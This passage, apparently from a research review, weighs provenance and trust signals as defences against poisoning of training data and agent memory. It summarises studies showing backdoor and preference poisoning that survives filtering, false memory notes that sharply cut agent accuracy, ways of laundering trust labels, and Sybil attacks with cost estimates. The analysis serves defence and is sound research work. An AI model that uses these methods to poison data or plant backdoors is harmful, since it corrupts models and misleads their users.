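The best argument for using source signals despite these losses is that a filter may fail to detect poisoned text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed this with fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one model to answer ordinary questions briefly while secretly loving a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or in which another model detected any sympathy for it. The remaining data looked like a set of short answers, such as that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Models trained on it still came to favour the target.

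The attack survived 11 defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. In one defence, a model that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests after the random deletion, and in 60% after another defence in which a model rewrote every answer. One defence, a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, stopped one of four attacks. The team recommends combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

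This is weaker evidence about web crawls than it may seem, because the datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poisoned answers. In a further test, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40%. No ordinary web attacker could supply that share of a pretraining corpus. But a company that buys or downloads a fine-tuning dataset could easily get all of it from one supplier, so in that case knowing the supplier matters a great deal.

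False statements also pass text filters. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory system, which stores the notes an AI agent keeps between conversations. Its filters caught 83% of hidden instructions in one test but none of 360 plainly worded false notes. A filter would need the right answer to reject such a note. The false notes made up only 1.2% of the memory but reduced the agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

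Source rules are also more effective against larger attacks. The agent backdoor that worked best in Hu and colleagues' experiments used around half a million documents. With a cap of ten documents per domain, an attacker would need 50,000 domains, which would cost $600,000 a year and be hard to register unnoticed. The same attack through comments would take about 12.6 million of them. By applying the cap to bought domains as well, a builder could make such an attack impractical, though the cap adds only a few hundred dollars to the price of a simple backdoor.

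### How much weight to give trust

Karunanidhi's experiment also shows how difficult it is to choose a trust weight. The memory system ranks notes by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. An untrusted note beats a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight.

Here 0.7 is the difference between the two sources' trust scores. With the system's standard weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the threshold was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The attacker had worded the false notes like the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. The trust score therefore made almost no difference, and accuracy was 32%. Increasing the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy improved to 48%.

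The stronger setting worked by excluding all untrusted notes. In a version without poison, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, it reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%. The experiment covers one memory system and 120 questions, and its author works for the company that makes the system, though the results are unfavorable to the system. A corpus builder who adds a site score to a text-quality score could face the same choice between a small penalty, which an attacker can outweigh by improving the text, and one large enough to exclude untrusted sites altogether.

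Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved notes that come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. The idea suits an agent that reads 15 notes at a time better than a training corpus. In a corpus of 443 million documents, a 10% limit on low-trust sites would still allow 44 million documents from them, and the attacker needs only 250. The builder would also need a limit for each source.

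### Laundering a trust label

A trust label protects the builder only if the correct label stays with the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how text can lose its label in an agent's memory. An agent reads a web page and rewrites it as a note, which later looks like the user's own preference or an approved procedure. The note then has authority the page never had, even if nothing in its wording is suspicious.

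*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested three ways to launder an attacker's text: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several copies that seem to confirm each other. It then measured how often eight models carried out a harmful action, such as a payment. A defence that scored each note's content stopped every direct attack, but laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time, the same as with no defence. Tracking which sources each note came from reduced that rate to 47%.

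Another defence failed in the same test, but *PerMIT* (2026) cautions against generalising to other versions of it, which may do better, because Louck's version treated everything in memory as trusted.

All three methods have counterparts on the web:

| In an agent's memory | In a training corpus |
|---|---|
| The agent summarises a bad page | A builder's model rewrites a bad page and the new text loses its web address |
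| A trusted tool repeats the text | A newspaper or Wikipedia article repeats a claim from a propaganda site |
| Several planted notes agree | Several of the attacker's domains publish the same claim |

A builder can prevent the first problem by copying the original page's address and trust label to the rewritten text. This matters most for planted claims, which usually survive rewriting. The second is much harder to prevent, since the crawler collects only the newspaper's page and has no record of where a reporter got each sentence.

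Louck's remedy sets a note's label when the note first arrives and passes that label on to everything derived from it. Untrusted information can then trigger an action only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves. This stopped every attack in the tests without blocking legitimate actions. *PerMIT* similarly requires more endorsements than the number of certified identities an attacker could control, but acknowledges that honest reviewers can still approve poison by mistake.

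The remedy would be less effective for training text. It requires the true origin of every stored item, but a crawler can usually identify only the server that sent a page. It also protects only the agents' actions. Louck reports that planted text still biased their answers under every defence, including the new one, and a corpus builder is trying to prevent that kind of influence. Training also has no later step at which someone could ask for a second source.

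### What the security agencies recommend

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but it includes advice for people who collect training data. It recommends using authoritative sources where possible, keeping signed records of where data came from, and using hashes to detect changes. It also recommends content credentials, but notes that these don't show whether content is true.

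The agencies are more pessimistic about web crawls because crawls have no trusted curators to notice malicious edits. Like Carlini and colleagues, they have little faith in judgements about which domains to trust. The agencies call such judgements "ad-hoc and insufficient" and recommend looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

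A consensus rule is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. If a builder required every text to appear on ten domains, an attacker could publish all 250 documents on ten new domains for $120. Adding a cap of ten documents per domain would raise the cost to $3,000, because the attacker would need 2,500 copies on 250 domains. The ten-domain requirement would also remove most original writing, such as a local reporter's only account of a council meeting. It also conflicts with deduplication, so the builder would have to count the copies before deleting them.

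The guidance also proposes adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. The 250-document study, which appeared several months later, suggests this offers little protection against a simple backdoor.

The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". They don't specify what that infrastructure should be. They also say that prescribing exact methods for filtering malicious text at web scale is currently impractical, and describe the work as "a best-effort endeavor".
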